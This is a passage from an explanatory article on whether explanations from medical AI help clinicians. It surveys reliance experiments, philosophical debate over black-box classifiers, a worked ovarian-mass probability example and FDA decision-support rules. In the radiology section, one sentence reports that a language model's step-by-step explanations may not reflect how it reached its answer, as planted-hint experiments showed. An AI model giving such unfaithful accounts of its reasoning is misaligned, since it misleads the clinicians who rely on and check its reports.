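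The finding about under-reliance also depends on how often the advice was right. With 40 right and 10 wrong predictions, readers who reject 15% of the right ones and accept 40% of the wrong ones make 6 errors of under-reliance and 4 of over-reliance. If only 30 of the 50 predictions were right, the same rates would produce 4.5 and 8. A hospital that buys a less accurate classifier should therefore worry more about over-reliance than this study suggests.

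Written explanations can also help. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave physicians radiology cases with a language model's suggested diagnosis. When the diagnosis came with a step-by-step explanation, the physicians' accuracy was 12.2% higher than without the model and 7.2% higher than with the diagnosis alone. But according to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors are used to, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. The written steps may not have been how the model reached its answer, a mismatch that experiments with planted hints have shown in other models. Even so, a radiologist can compare each step with the image, which she can't do with a list of names.

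In several other experiments, most of the benefit came from the prediction, and the explanation added little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI and a heat map, but the gain from the heat map was not statistically significant. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues had clinicians estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Predictions cut the average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations cut it to 14.3 days, a difference that could be due to chance. Some clinicians did worse with explanations than without them, so a small average effect can hide the fact that explanations help some people and mislead others.

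### Skin diagnosis by doctors and by the public

The largest recent comparison appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. An earlier version, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), describes two experiments. In the first, 623 people without medical training decided whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was always right about ten and wrong about two. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence, and some also saw a heat map, similar images or an explanation by a language model. The table shows how each version changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

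| Shown with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language model's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. They made people follow the AI more often without helping them judge when to follow it. The language model's explanations had the best overall results only because the AI was right five times out of six. Compared with confidence alone, they added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, the explanations would do more harm than good with an AI that was right less than about 58% of the time.

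In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the much harder task of naming the skin disease in each photograph without a list of options. Without AI, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time, and AI raised that by 21.5 points. The gain was 25.8 points with the prediction and its confidence, and 17.7 points with the language model's explanation. This difference is the basis for Zewe's statement, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. But the 8.1-point difference is not statistically significant, and its confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse with the explanation to 4.4 points better. The experiment gives no good reason to think that the explanations improved the physicians' accuracy, but it doesn't establish that they reduced it.

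Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues also conclude from this that the physicians resisted the AI's errors. But the physicians were right about only one in nine of the photographs the AI got wrong to begin with, so their accuracy on those photographs could have fallen by only about 11 points even if they had followed every wrong prediction.

The researchers' measure of deference has a similar weakness. It classed participants as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each photograph would get two in a row wrong 78% of the time (0.885 × 0.885), and so could easily count as deferential. On the same task, 320 medical students were deferential more often than the physicians, but knowing less about skin disease would also have produced that result.

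The language model's explanations did make the physicians' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with the explanations and 0.08 without AI. A doctor who knows when she is unsure can ask a dermatologist, an option the experiment did not include.

### When an explanation gives the error away

These results suggest that clinicians with less training in a task respond more strongly to advice. Correct advice helped them more in Gaube's X-ray experiment, and wrong advice hurt them more in Dratsch's mammography experiment. Xu, quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, suggests this is because an expert can test an explanation against what she already knows, whereas for a less experienced person "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence".

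Expertise helps little if an explanation looks equally sensible whether the output is right or wrong. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) examined this with 85 healthcare practitioners who read chest X-rays with help from an AI whose advice and explanations both contained errors. Explanations helped when their quality matched that of the advice. Practitioners did worse when a correct answer came with a poor explanation, and also when a wrong answer came with a factually correct explanation, because the explanation persuaded them to agree. An explanation that cites a raised CA-125 but omits the patient's endometriosis could mislead a doctor in this way.

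People are more likely to catch an error when they can check every step themselves. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the American law school admission test, which include all the information needed to answer them.

| Shown to participants | Agreed with correct AI answers | Corrected wrong AI answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
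| Answer and its probability | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Here the language model's explanations improved both kinds of decision. Judging from the figures, the AI was right 60% of the time. Participants who saw these explanations did better than the AI alone, but they still failed to correct more than half of its mistakes. Everyone else would have done better by copying the AI. Similar explanations may have misled the lay people in the skin experiment because few of them could have checked a statement about an "irregular border" in the same way.

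An explanation can also speed up a decision without improving it. Prinster and colleagues (2024) gave 220 physicians chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. Some saw a local explanation, which marked the important part of the X-ray, and others saw a global one, which compared the X-ray with typical images of the disease. When the advice was right, accuracy was 92.8% with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, accuracy was 23.6% with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones. Physicians with local explanations accepted the advice faster, whether or not it was right. Every physician saw some kind of explanation, so the experiment cannot show how they would have done without one.

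There is less evidence about time pressure. In a 2025 study by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI. In 7% of cases, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but the errors tended to be larger. Checking an explanation also takes time, so a doctor with ten minutes per patient may look only at the answer. In the brain-scan study, correct advice with annotations saved less than two seconds per scan, a difference that could be due to chance.

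### Deciding before seeing the output

One remedy is to have clinicians record their own judgement before they see the AI's suggestion. Xu and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning participants to see the suggestion before or after giving their first answer. Among physicians who received the language model's explanations, the share counted as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI came first. But the order made no clear difference to final accuracy. Physicians who saw the AI first were 2 points less accurate, with a confidence interval from 9.1 points less to 5.0 points more.

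A 2022 experiment by Fogliato and colleagues suggests why deferring less to AI may not improve clinicians' decisions. Nineteen veterinary radiologists read X-rays of animals with AI advice, and some had to give a provisional answer first. Those who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. People tend to stick to an answer they have committed to, so requiring a provisional answer may replace over-reliance with under-reliance. The requirement makes most sense where the clinician is at least as good as the classifier, or where a missed error would be very harmful.

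Interfaces can also force people to think before they accept an answer. In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues tested three such designs on 199 online volunteers, who chose healthier ingredients for meals. One design asked for a decision before showing the AI's suggestion, another made people wait for the suggestion, and the third showed it only on request. People using these designs followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who immediately saw a suggestion and an explanation. But they liked the designs less, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work.

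Sleep specialists showed the same conflict between what worked and what they preferred. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) recruited eight professionals who mark brief awakenings in overnight recordings. They worked alone, with a black-box AI, or with one that also showed confidence scores and the signals behind each detection. They received the AI's help either from the start or only as a check on marks they had already made.

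When the specialists used the AI as a later check, the version with explanations improved the median accuracy of individual marks by about 30% compared with the black box. Checking later took longer than having help from the start, which most participants preferred. Kraft and colleagues measured these gains against the same clinical standard they had used to train the AI. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the eight specialists adopting that standard, which may or may not suit other sleep laboratories.

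### Showing when the system is unsure

A classifier can display a probability to help clinicians know when to be careful. In the law-school experiment, probabilities made participants more cautious but no more accurate. They corrected more of the AI's wrong answers but also rejected more of its right ones. A probability of 70% means that about three in ten such answers are wrong, but it doesn't identify which ones.

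Hospitals can use an AI model's uncertainty to decide which cases to send to physicians. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* examined chest X-rays for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. The AI model was more accurate than physicians on the easier X-rays but less accurate on the difficult ones. When either was uncertain, the other was often right. Having the AI read the X-rays first and refer uncertain cases to physicians gave better results than either achieved alone.

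This arrangement does not require clinicians to judge an explanation, but it depends on the model's confidence being low when it is likely to be wrong. A network that has learned the style of a letter in the corner of an X-ray may give a wrong answer with complete confidence, and no physician would see that X-ray. The hospital would also need to send physicians a random sample of the confident cases, much as a laboratory runs control samples.

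Combining two kinds of explanation may also help. In the *Fool Me Once?* experiment, explanations in words led to substantial over-reliance, and adding heat maps reduced it, possibly because clinicians have a reason to doubt the answer when the two disagree, as when the text describes the left lung and the heat map highlights the right. They get no such warning when both explanations are wrong in the same way.

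### What vignettes leave out

Most of these experiments used vignettes, which are short written cases or single images that participants judge on a screen. Researchers know the right answer to each vignette and can plant errors, but they have to plant many to learn anything. Half of the AI predictions in Jabbour's experiment came from biased models, and Dratsch made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong. A radiologist who sees one error in 200 may become much less watchful than a participant who sees one in four. On the other hand, an experimenter can choose errors that are unusually hard to notice.

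Participants also have less information than they would at work. The physicians in the skin experiment saw a photograph without the patient's age or history, and could not touch the skin or ask how long the rash had been there. The doctor of the woman with bloating could order an ultrasound before deciding whether to believe the "high risk" result. Experiments that do not allow further tests may exaggerate how much a wrong output affects care. They may also underestimate the effect, because staff in real clinics can be tired or interrupted, and a doctor who overrides software may worry about being sued.

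A study in which clinicians work through cases for an hour can't show how their decisions would change over months. Clinicians might learn where their software fails, if somebody tells them the outcomes. They might equally stop checking its results after a long run of correct ones, or lose some of the skill they need to check them.

Other weaknesses come from how the studies were designed. In the neurosurgeons' study, everyone worked without AI first, then with predictions, then with heat maps, so practice could account for some of the improvement. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an automation bias study with the same fixed order, in which six breast radiologists read 200 examinations, with at least a month between readings. Six people are also too few to show how radiologists in general behave. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*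 rated only eight of the studies it reviewed, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias. One of those eight was a survey in which 97 clinicians rated heat maps highly for trust, but it did not measure whether their decisions improved.

Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) reviewed 82 user studies in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* and concluded that the value of explanations in practice has yet to be shown. Kraft and colleagues cite reviews in which only about 5% of evaluations, across all fields, involved real users doing their actual work.

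One obstacle to a better test is the number of women it would need. Suppose explanations reduced the share of breast cancers that radiologists miss at screening from 20% to 15%. A trial would need about 900 women with cancer in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. In the Swedish MASAI trial, about 8 women in 1,000 had a cancer found at screening or soon after. At that rate, the new trial would have to screen about 110,000 women with explanations and as many without, which would make it roughly twice the size of MASAI.

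## Whether clinicians should insist on reasons

A trial large enough to show whether explanations help patients may be years away, and meanwhile clinicians have to decide whether to accept software that gives no reasons. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on the question and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one. Of two authors who came up repeatedly, Luciano Floridi would add explainability to the four usual principles of medical ethics (respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice), while Alex London thinks that accuracy matters more.

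### The argument from aspirin and lithium

London, a philosopher, published his argument in 2019. In outline, it runs:

1. Doctors are right to use some treatments that nobody can explain, because studies show that the treatments work.
2. A classifier that nobody can explain is like one of these treatments.
3. Doctors are therefore right to use such a classifier if studies show that it is accurate.

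In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (2023), Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard discuss another author's example of aspirin, which doctors prescribed for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. Doctors have also used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain.

London adds that plausible theories have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed they were wrong. Blackman and Veerapen quote a similar case, in which doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats and more of the patients died. In both cases the doctors' reasoning made sense but needed to be tested in a trial.

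*Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022) gives the older example of citrus fruit, which saved sailors from scurvy long before anyone had heard of vitamin C. Later events are less favourable to London's argument, though. The British navy replaced lemons with West Indian limes, whose juice contains much less of the vitamin, and scurvy reappeared on polar expeditions. The evidence was about lemons, and nobody knew enough about the mechanism to see that the change of fruit mattered. Knowing how a test works is useful in the same way, because it helps people judge which changes call for new evidence.

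### How far a classifier resembles a drug

Whether clinicians should insist on reasons depends largely on whether a classifier is like aspirin. Pierce and colleagues cite two differences that Carissa Véliz and her co-authors identified. Unlike aspirin, many algorithms change as they receive new data. People also determine how an algorithm works, whereas nature determines how aspirin works. A developer can often choose a model that is easier to understand, an option chemists don't have with aspirin.

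Evidence about drugs also tends to carry over better from one place to another. Critics quoted by Blackman and Veerapen mention a program for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many of the images at a hospital in Thailand because they were too poorly lit. Blackman and Veerapen reply that such failures come from the training data and the testing, and they are right that explaining each output would not prevent them. But the lighting in a clinic does not affect whether a drug works, so a doctor should be slower to rely on a study done elsewhere if it tested a classifier than if it tested a drug.

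Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, point out that when a doctor does not understand a blood test, some specialist usually does, and that even when nobody can explain how a drug works, she can find out the age, sex and ethnic background of the people who took it in trials. A neural network might rely on a jumble of education, distance to work, coffee consumption, hair colour and holidays in Italy, from which she could learn nothing useful. However, she can ask who took part in a classifier's validation study, as with a drug trial. She still lacks a specialist who could work out why a particular result was wrong, as chemists did for Jennifer Rufer.

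A bigger problem with the analogy is that trials of a painkiller measure pain, which is what patients care about, while studies of a classifier's accuracy measure whether its outputs match the correct diagnoses. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard stress that better diagnoses do not automatically lead to better health. A classifier tested in a trial like MASAI is the closer counterpart of a well-tested drug, and London himself wants prospective trials with outcomes that matter to patients. Lunde found such studies for hardly any authorised devices, so London's argument supports few of the classifiers now on sale.

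### Whether a doctor may believe an output she cannot follow

In their 2026 defence of post hoc explanations, Hatherley and colleagues use Maya Krishnan's list of three problems. The justification problem is whether a doctor may believe an output she cannot understand. The antidiscrimination problem is whether she can tell that an output is biased, and the reconciliation problem is what she should do when she disagrees with it. Krishnan's article is titled *Against Interpretability*, so her list should not be taken as support for demanding reasons.

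The argument about justification goes like this:

1. A doctor should treat patients only on the basis of beliefs that she is justified in holding.
2. She is justified in accepting an output only if she understands how the system reached it.
3. Nobody understands how a black box reached its output.
4. She should therefore not treat patients on the basis of that output.

The philosophers Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma accept that a doctor needs reliable knowledge that a treatment will probably help, but they hold that a system's reliability can justify a belief even when nobody can follow how the system works. According to Pierce and colleagues, Durán and Jongsma also argue that a program for revealing what happens inside a black box only shifts the problem to that program, which the doctor then has to trust.

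Babic, Gerke and colleagues (*Science*, 2021) compare classifiers with approved drugs. Many doctors know little about the trial that led the FDA to approve a drug, but their trust is justified because they know that the FDA approved it and that other experts continue to examine it. By the same reasoning, trust in a classifier is justified only if somebody has examined it properly, but 510(k) clearance usually involves no clinical trial.

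Measured reliability is also an imperfect guide, because a doctor always knows more about her patient than a study's average reflects. Suppose 80% of a classifier's positive results are right overall, but only 50% are right in women with endometriosis. A doctor whose patient has endometriosis should use the 50% figure. If nobody has measured it, a faithful explanation showing that the result depended mainly on CA-125 would give her reason to doubt the result, because endometriosis raises CA-125. An explanation can therefore help when accuracy hasn't been measured for patients like hers, although a list of the classifier's inputs would have prompted much the same doubt.

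Pierce and colleagues argue that accuracy is enough to justify a decision for today's patient, provided that researchers keep looking for causes so that care improves for future patients. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, describe a stricter view held by Florian Boge and Axel Mosig, who want medical explanations to be testable and linked to causal hypotheses. A heat map with a red patch over a tumour would hardly meet that standard, but the claim "This pattern marks tissue with abnormal blood vessels" would, because a pathologist could examine the tissue and find that the claim is false. Such a finding could improve future treatment, but the doctor seldom has time to wait for it.

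### Whether post hoc explanations are a false comfort

Babic and colleagues accept readable models but object to regulators requiring post hoc explanations. A doctor who reads such an explanation may wrongly believe she understands the black box, which they call "ersatz understanding". They also warn that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation. After an accident, an investigator might have to piece together approximate explanations of several components, which could make the cause harder to find.

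Hatherley and colleagues think that even a rough explanation can help a doctor predict how a system behaves. They would combine post hoc explanations with what Mark Theunissen and Jacob Browning call institutional explanations, which cover who designed the system, what its designers did to avoid bias, and how they involved the people who would use it.

The two positions are closer than they sound, because explanations can be useful without being worth requiring. In the experiments described in the last section, they sometimes helped and sometimes misled. Much of the justification in Hatherley's proposal also seems to come from the institutional information, which a supplier can provide without a heat map. A hospital would have a weak case for refusing a well-tested classifier only because it lacked a post hoc explanation.

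### Bias that a single explanation cannot show

Critics also worry that if nobody can follow a classifier's reasoning, unfair treatment of some patients will go unnoticed. But researchers can find many such biases by counting errors. If a classifier detects 90 of 100 cancers in one group of women and 75 of 100 in another, it serves the second group worse, however it works. A doctor would struggle to learn this from explanations of individual cases, because she sees one patient at a time and an explanation such as "CA-125 and age" may look reasonable for each.

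Blackman and Veerapen add that poor training data affect readable models as much as black boxes. That is true, although critics of the kidney formula had an easier task because they could point to its race factor.

However, counting errors can fail to reveal bias if nobody thinks to compare the groups, and the recorded outcomes may themselves be biased. If doctors in the training hospitals often missed a disease in one group, a classifier that also misses it will appear accurate. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues examined an American program that selected patients for extra care, using predicted medical costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Because hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. One has to know what the program predicts to notice that flaw. This knowledge is part of the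 test mechanism and need not involve a case explanation.

Babic and colleagues make an exception for rationing, such as when a hospital has too few dialysis machines and uses software to decide who gets one. They would prefer a readable model with rules fixed in advance, even if it is less accurate, because patients who lose out should be able to see that the procedure was fair. Blackman and Veerapen answer that a black box can advise a person who then makes the decision and gives the reasons. This works only if that person weighs something besides the software's ranking. Otherwise, the only reason she can honestly give a patient is his place in it.

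### A mass that looks benign to the doctor

A worked example suggests that a clinician can rationally resolve a disagreement with a black box, though some writers quoted by Blackman and Veerapen think this can be impossible. A gynaecologist examines an ultrasound scan of an ovarian mass and judges the mass benign, but an image classifier labels it malignant. In her clinic, 20% of such masses are malignant. She detects 80% of the cancers and correctly identifies 90% of the benign masses. The classifier correctly identifies 90% of each, so it is slightly more accurate than she is.

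If they make their mistakes independently, 1,000 past patients would divide up like this:

| Doctor's judgement | Classifier's output | Cancer | Benign | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | Malignant | 144 | 8 | 95% |
| Malignant | Benign | 16 | 72 | 18% |
| Benign | Malignant | 36 | 72 | 33% |
| Benign | Benign | 4 | 648 | 0.6% |

Bjerring and Busch assume that a doctor should, other things being equal, adopt the verdict of a more accurate system. Here she would conclude that the mass is malignant, although two out of three such masses are benign. If she kept her own verdict, she might send home a woman with a 33% chance of cancer. She would do better to base her decision on that probability than on either verdict. It is high enough to refer the woman to a cancer surgeon, even though the mass is probably benign.

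Her hospital can check the independence assumption by looking up past cases in which the doctors judged a mass benign and the classifier did not. If 36 of 108 such women had cancer, the true cancer rate in such cases is probably between 25% and 43%. Few hospitals keep these records, but they can collect them without access to the classifier's workings.

Accuracy evidence cannot show whether this woman belongs with the 36 or with the 72. A case explanation might help with that, depending on its content:

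- The classifier may have responded to a small solid area that the doctor overlooked. She looks again and finds it. If doctors find such an area in 60% of the cancers in this group and 10% of the benign masses, its likelihood ratio is 6, and the probability of cancer rises from 33% to 75%.
- The classifier may have responded to the measuring marks that a sonographer placed on the image. If the marks account for 5% of the correct "malignant" outputs in this group and 40% of the wrong ones, the likelihood ratio is 0.125, and the probability falls to 6%.
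- A heat map may colour the whole mass. She already knew that the mass was the issue, so the probability stays at 33%. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard make the same point about highlighted features, which give a doctor little reason to accept a result that she disagrees with.

Faithfulness matters much more for the measuring marks than for the solid area. The doctor can see the solid area for herself, so it counts as evidence even if the classifier never used it. But if she dismisses the warning because of the marks when the classifier was responding to the tumour, a wrong explanation has led her to ignore a correct result. She should have someone remove the marks from the image and run the classifier again. Babic and colleagues recommend letting users request outputs for altered inputs.

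She could also order another test. If an MRI scan had a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and its errors were independent of the earlier ones, a positive result would raise the probability to 82% and a negative one would lower it to 5%. The scan would be about as informative as the explanations about the solid area and the marks, and she could check its accuracy in published studies. However, an explanation takes seconds and doesn't require a scanner, so it may be more useful in an emergency or in a hospital without one.

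Some disagreements between doctors and programs arise because they define terms differently. Pierce and colleagues cite a review of programs that predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, which found 44 different definitions of the condition. Most of the programs supposedly followed the same international definition, but many ignored urine output, the criterion that best predicts how patients fare. Even "patient weight" could mean a measured, estimated or ideal weight. A doctor who disagrees with "kidney injury" on the screen might therefore be using a different definition. The classifier for ovarian masses could cause the same confusion if its developers counted borderline tumours, which seldom spread, as malignant. The supplier can clear this up for every patient with a single written statement of its definitions.

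### The price of insisting

London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" if nobody has shown that its benefits make up for any loss of accuracy. If a black box detects 90 of 100 cancers and a readable model detects 86, a hospital that chooses the readable model will miss four more cancers in every 100.

Blackman and Veerapen argue that requiring a model to be explainable can never improve accuracy, because explainable models are a subset of all possible models and the best of them cannot outperform the best model of any kind. This is mathematically correct, but developers have limited data and never find the best possible model. A restriction that stops a model from memorising its training cases can improve the one they build. On ordinary patient records, requiring explainability often seems to sacrifice almost no accuracy, as the review of 71 studies suggested.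 The dilemma is more serious for images.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard question whether the extra accuracy would benefit patients. People often reject an algorithm's advice even after watching it do well, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. It is more common among experts, people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and people who find it opaque. If doctors act on 80% of the black box's correct alerts, 72 of the 100 women with cancer benefit. The readable model, which detects 86, would help more women if doctors acted on more than about 84% of its correct alerts.

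As Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard say, doctors' preference for readable models gives suppliers a reason to build them, even if that preference is a prejudice. It gives an individual doctor much less reason to insist on one. If she ignores good alerts, she cannot cite the resulting harm as proof that they needed explanations. Hospitals can also reduce doctors' aversion to opaque models in other ways. According to Babic and colleagues, people accept an algorithm's predictions more readily when they can interact with it.

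Accuracy also matters less for some tasks than for others. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard cite interviews in which some pathologists wanted software only to flag suspicious areas for them to examine themselves. One said that the software did not have to be very accurate. This is reasonable if the pathologist still examines the rest of the slide, but risky if she looks only at the flagged areas.

### The charge of a double standard

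Doctors often cannot explain their own judgements. Abgrall and colleagues give the example of admitting a patient to intensive care, which can involve intuition or unconscious bias. John Zerilli and colleagues, quoted by Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, observe that people are frequently wrong about their real motives and invent reasons afterwards. Some argue that if patients accept such judgements from doctors, it is inconsistent to demand more explanation from software. Hendrik Kempt and colleagues therefore propose "relative explainability", in which people would expect about as much explanation from AI as from human decision-makers.

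A human colleague's answers may be no more faithful than a language model's, even though she can be questioned. Hatherley and colleagues discuss a manager who says he is rejecting a proposal for lack of money, when he is really worried about his own position. The lack of money is real and a good reason to reject the proposal. But his decision would not change if the money arrived, so nobody could rely on his stated reason to predict what he would do.

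Doctors can test each other's reasons much as the experiments tested a language model's rationale when they changed a patient's details. Suppose a radiologist calls a mass benign because its edge is smooth. If a sharper image shows a ragged edge and he still calls it benign, the smooth edge was not his reason, or at least not all of it. Software is easier to test this way because it can read the same scan a hundred times without remembering it.

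A better argument for treating software differently from doctors is that its mistakes can spread further. A radiologist's odd habit affects only his own patients, and a colleague may eventually notice it, whereas a supplier can install the same flaw in 500 hospitals on the same day. A doctor's training, her licence and the possibility of a complaint also help protect patients from her errors. These differences justify a higher standard for software, but they mainly support more testing before and after installation, and explaining each patient's result would be a poor substitute for that testing.

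Some use the accusation of a double standard to argue that AI needs no explanations, while Hatherley and colleagues use it to defend imperfect explanations, since people also rely on biased and overconfident ones from humans. A hospital could instead remove the double standard by expecting more of its doctors, for example by recording how often each radiologist is right, as it should already be doing for the software.

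### Clinical guidelines as black boxes

Blackman and Veerapen compare black boxes with clinical guidelines. About half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion without direct evidence, yet doctors consult guidelines every day and depart from them when a patient's situation calls for it. Blackman and Veerapen think doctors can treat a classifier's output the same way, as one consideration among several. They reject a popular comparison between black boxes and MRI scanners, because the radiologists who interpret the scans understand the physics.

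But a guideline, however weak its evidence, usually sets out which patients it covers and what to do, and many guidelines grade the evidence for each recommendation. A doctor can therefore see that her patient is an exception. If a system reports only "high risk", she can't tell which facts about the patient would make the advice inapplicable. The comparison shows that doctors may act on advice that lacks strong evidence if they keep using their own judgement, but not that they can judge a black box's advice as easily as a guideline's.

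### What doctors owe their patients

Bjerring and Busch are concerned with shared decisions, in which the doctor and patient exchange information and decide together. They imagine a highly accurate network that gives a patient called Mary a 92% risk of developing an aggressive breast cancer. She asks why her risk is so high, and nobody can tell her. In a second version of the case, the network recommends removing both breasts and gives hormone treatment, which Mary would prefer, a low chance of success. Their argument is roughly this:

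1. A patient can make an informed decision only if she can understand and weigh the relevant information.
2. The reasons for a recommendation are part of that information.
3. When the recommendation comes from a black box, neither she nor her doctor can know the reasons.
4. She therefore cannot make an informed decision about it.

Opponents deny that consent requires these reasons. Several writers quoted by Blackman and Veerapen say that consent has only ever required patients to understand the risks and benefits. Patients consent to gastric bypass surgery for obesity, for instance, although its mechanism is only partly understood. Blackman and Veerapen add that, by some estimates, as many as two in three patients have a symptom that their doctors never explain in biomedical terms. Nobody argues that patients with idiopathic diseases, whose causes are unknown, cannot consent to treatment.

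That comparison leaves out the difference between the cause of a disease and the evidence for a diagnosis. A doctor who diagnoses idiopathic lung scarring does not know what caused it, but she can show the patient the scarring on a scan. If she reaches a diagnosis by excluding alternatives, she can list them. With a black box she may know neither the cause nor the evidence. This matters less in practice for most cancers, because a biopsy comes before major treatment and a doctor can explain the result to the patient. That does not apply to Mary, who has a prediction but no tumour to biopsy.

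If Mary asks whether to take the 92% seriously, her doctor can answer with evidence of accuracy, since about 92 of every 100 women given that estimate developed the cancer. The question of hormone treatment is harder. Suppose the network gives the treatment a low chance of success because many past patients stopped taking the tablets when they had side effects. Mary is determined to keep taking them, so her chances may be better than the estimate. Her doctor should look for results among women who continued the treatment, since these could change Mary's choice, but would not think to do so without some idea of why the estimate was low.

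A treatment recommendation also needs more support than a diagnosis, because it implies that the treatment will cause an improvement. Mattioli and Pelillo cite Federica Russo and Jon Williamson's view that a causal claim needs both statistical evidence and a mechanism. London would accept a good trial without a mechanism. A recommendation from a network trained only on hospital records may have neither a trial nor a mechanism to support it, and could repeat the error of the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk. Mary's doctor should ask for trial evidence on the recommended operation in women like her before discussing the network's ranking.

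So the doctor should tell Mary what the estimate is and how often such estimates are right for women like her. The doctor should also explain the alternatives, the other evidence for and against the estimate, and what might happen if Mary waits. If nobody knows why the network produced its result, the doctor should say so. Some writers think patients also need to hear how doctors reached an upsetting diagnosis, because an explanation respects their dignity and helps them accept the diagnosis, but an invented explanation would do neither.

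### Accuracy or explanation: what the public prefers

The public seems to put accuracy first in medicine. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard cite a study by van der Veer and colleagues of two citizens' juries, in which ordinary people hear evidence and discuss a question before giving their views. The jurors were less likely to value explanations over accuracy in healthcare than in other settings. Abgrall and colleagues report that the public preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes, where a quick and correct decision affects the outcome. In criminal justice, people gave more weight to explanations because they wanted decisions to be fair and transparent.

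These preferences fit the exception for rationing, since a patient who loses a place on dialysis is more like a defendant than like someone having a stroke. But a juror choosing between accuracy and explanation knows which system is more accurate, and patients rarely do. The juries also show what people want from health services in general, while individual patients differ in how much detail they want about their own diagnosis, which a doctor can find out by asking.

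## What to ask for before use and at the bedside

The jurors in those studies knew how accurate each system was. A hospital about to buy a system has to find this out for itself, and the law requires suppliers to disclose only part of the information it needs.

### When American law exempts decision support

In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device, and the FDA regulates it. Congress exempted some decision support in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists the four criteria, all of which a program must meet to be exempt:

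1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an electrocardiograph.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives her recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its purpose includes letting her "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

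The software that turns the analyser's light signal into the woman's CA-125 level of 90 is a device. A program that reads the 90 from her record may be exempt, since the FDA generally counts a test result as medical information when its use is consistent with the test's labelling. But the Elecsys CA-125 filing covers only patients already diagnosed with ovarian cancer, so a classifier that uses the test to look for cancer in a woman with bloating might fail the second criterion.

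The FDA has relaxed its reading of the third criterion for exempting decision support software from its device rules. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) compares the guidance of 6 January 2026 with the 2022 version, which treated any program that gave a risk score for a specific disease as a device. The FDA now does not intend to enforce the device rules against a program that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. One of the FDA's examples is a program that predicts heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The same program would need FDA review if it predicted a heart attack in the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that developers cannot tell where the line falls between "the next 24 hours" and "the future".

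### What counts as reviewing the basis

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that suppliers provide:

- the intended use, users and patients;
- the inputs, with their relevance, how to obtain them and the quality they need;
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, with enough about the data and results for a professional to judge whether they apply to her patients;
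- information about the particular patient, including any missing or unexpected inputs.

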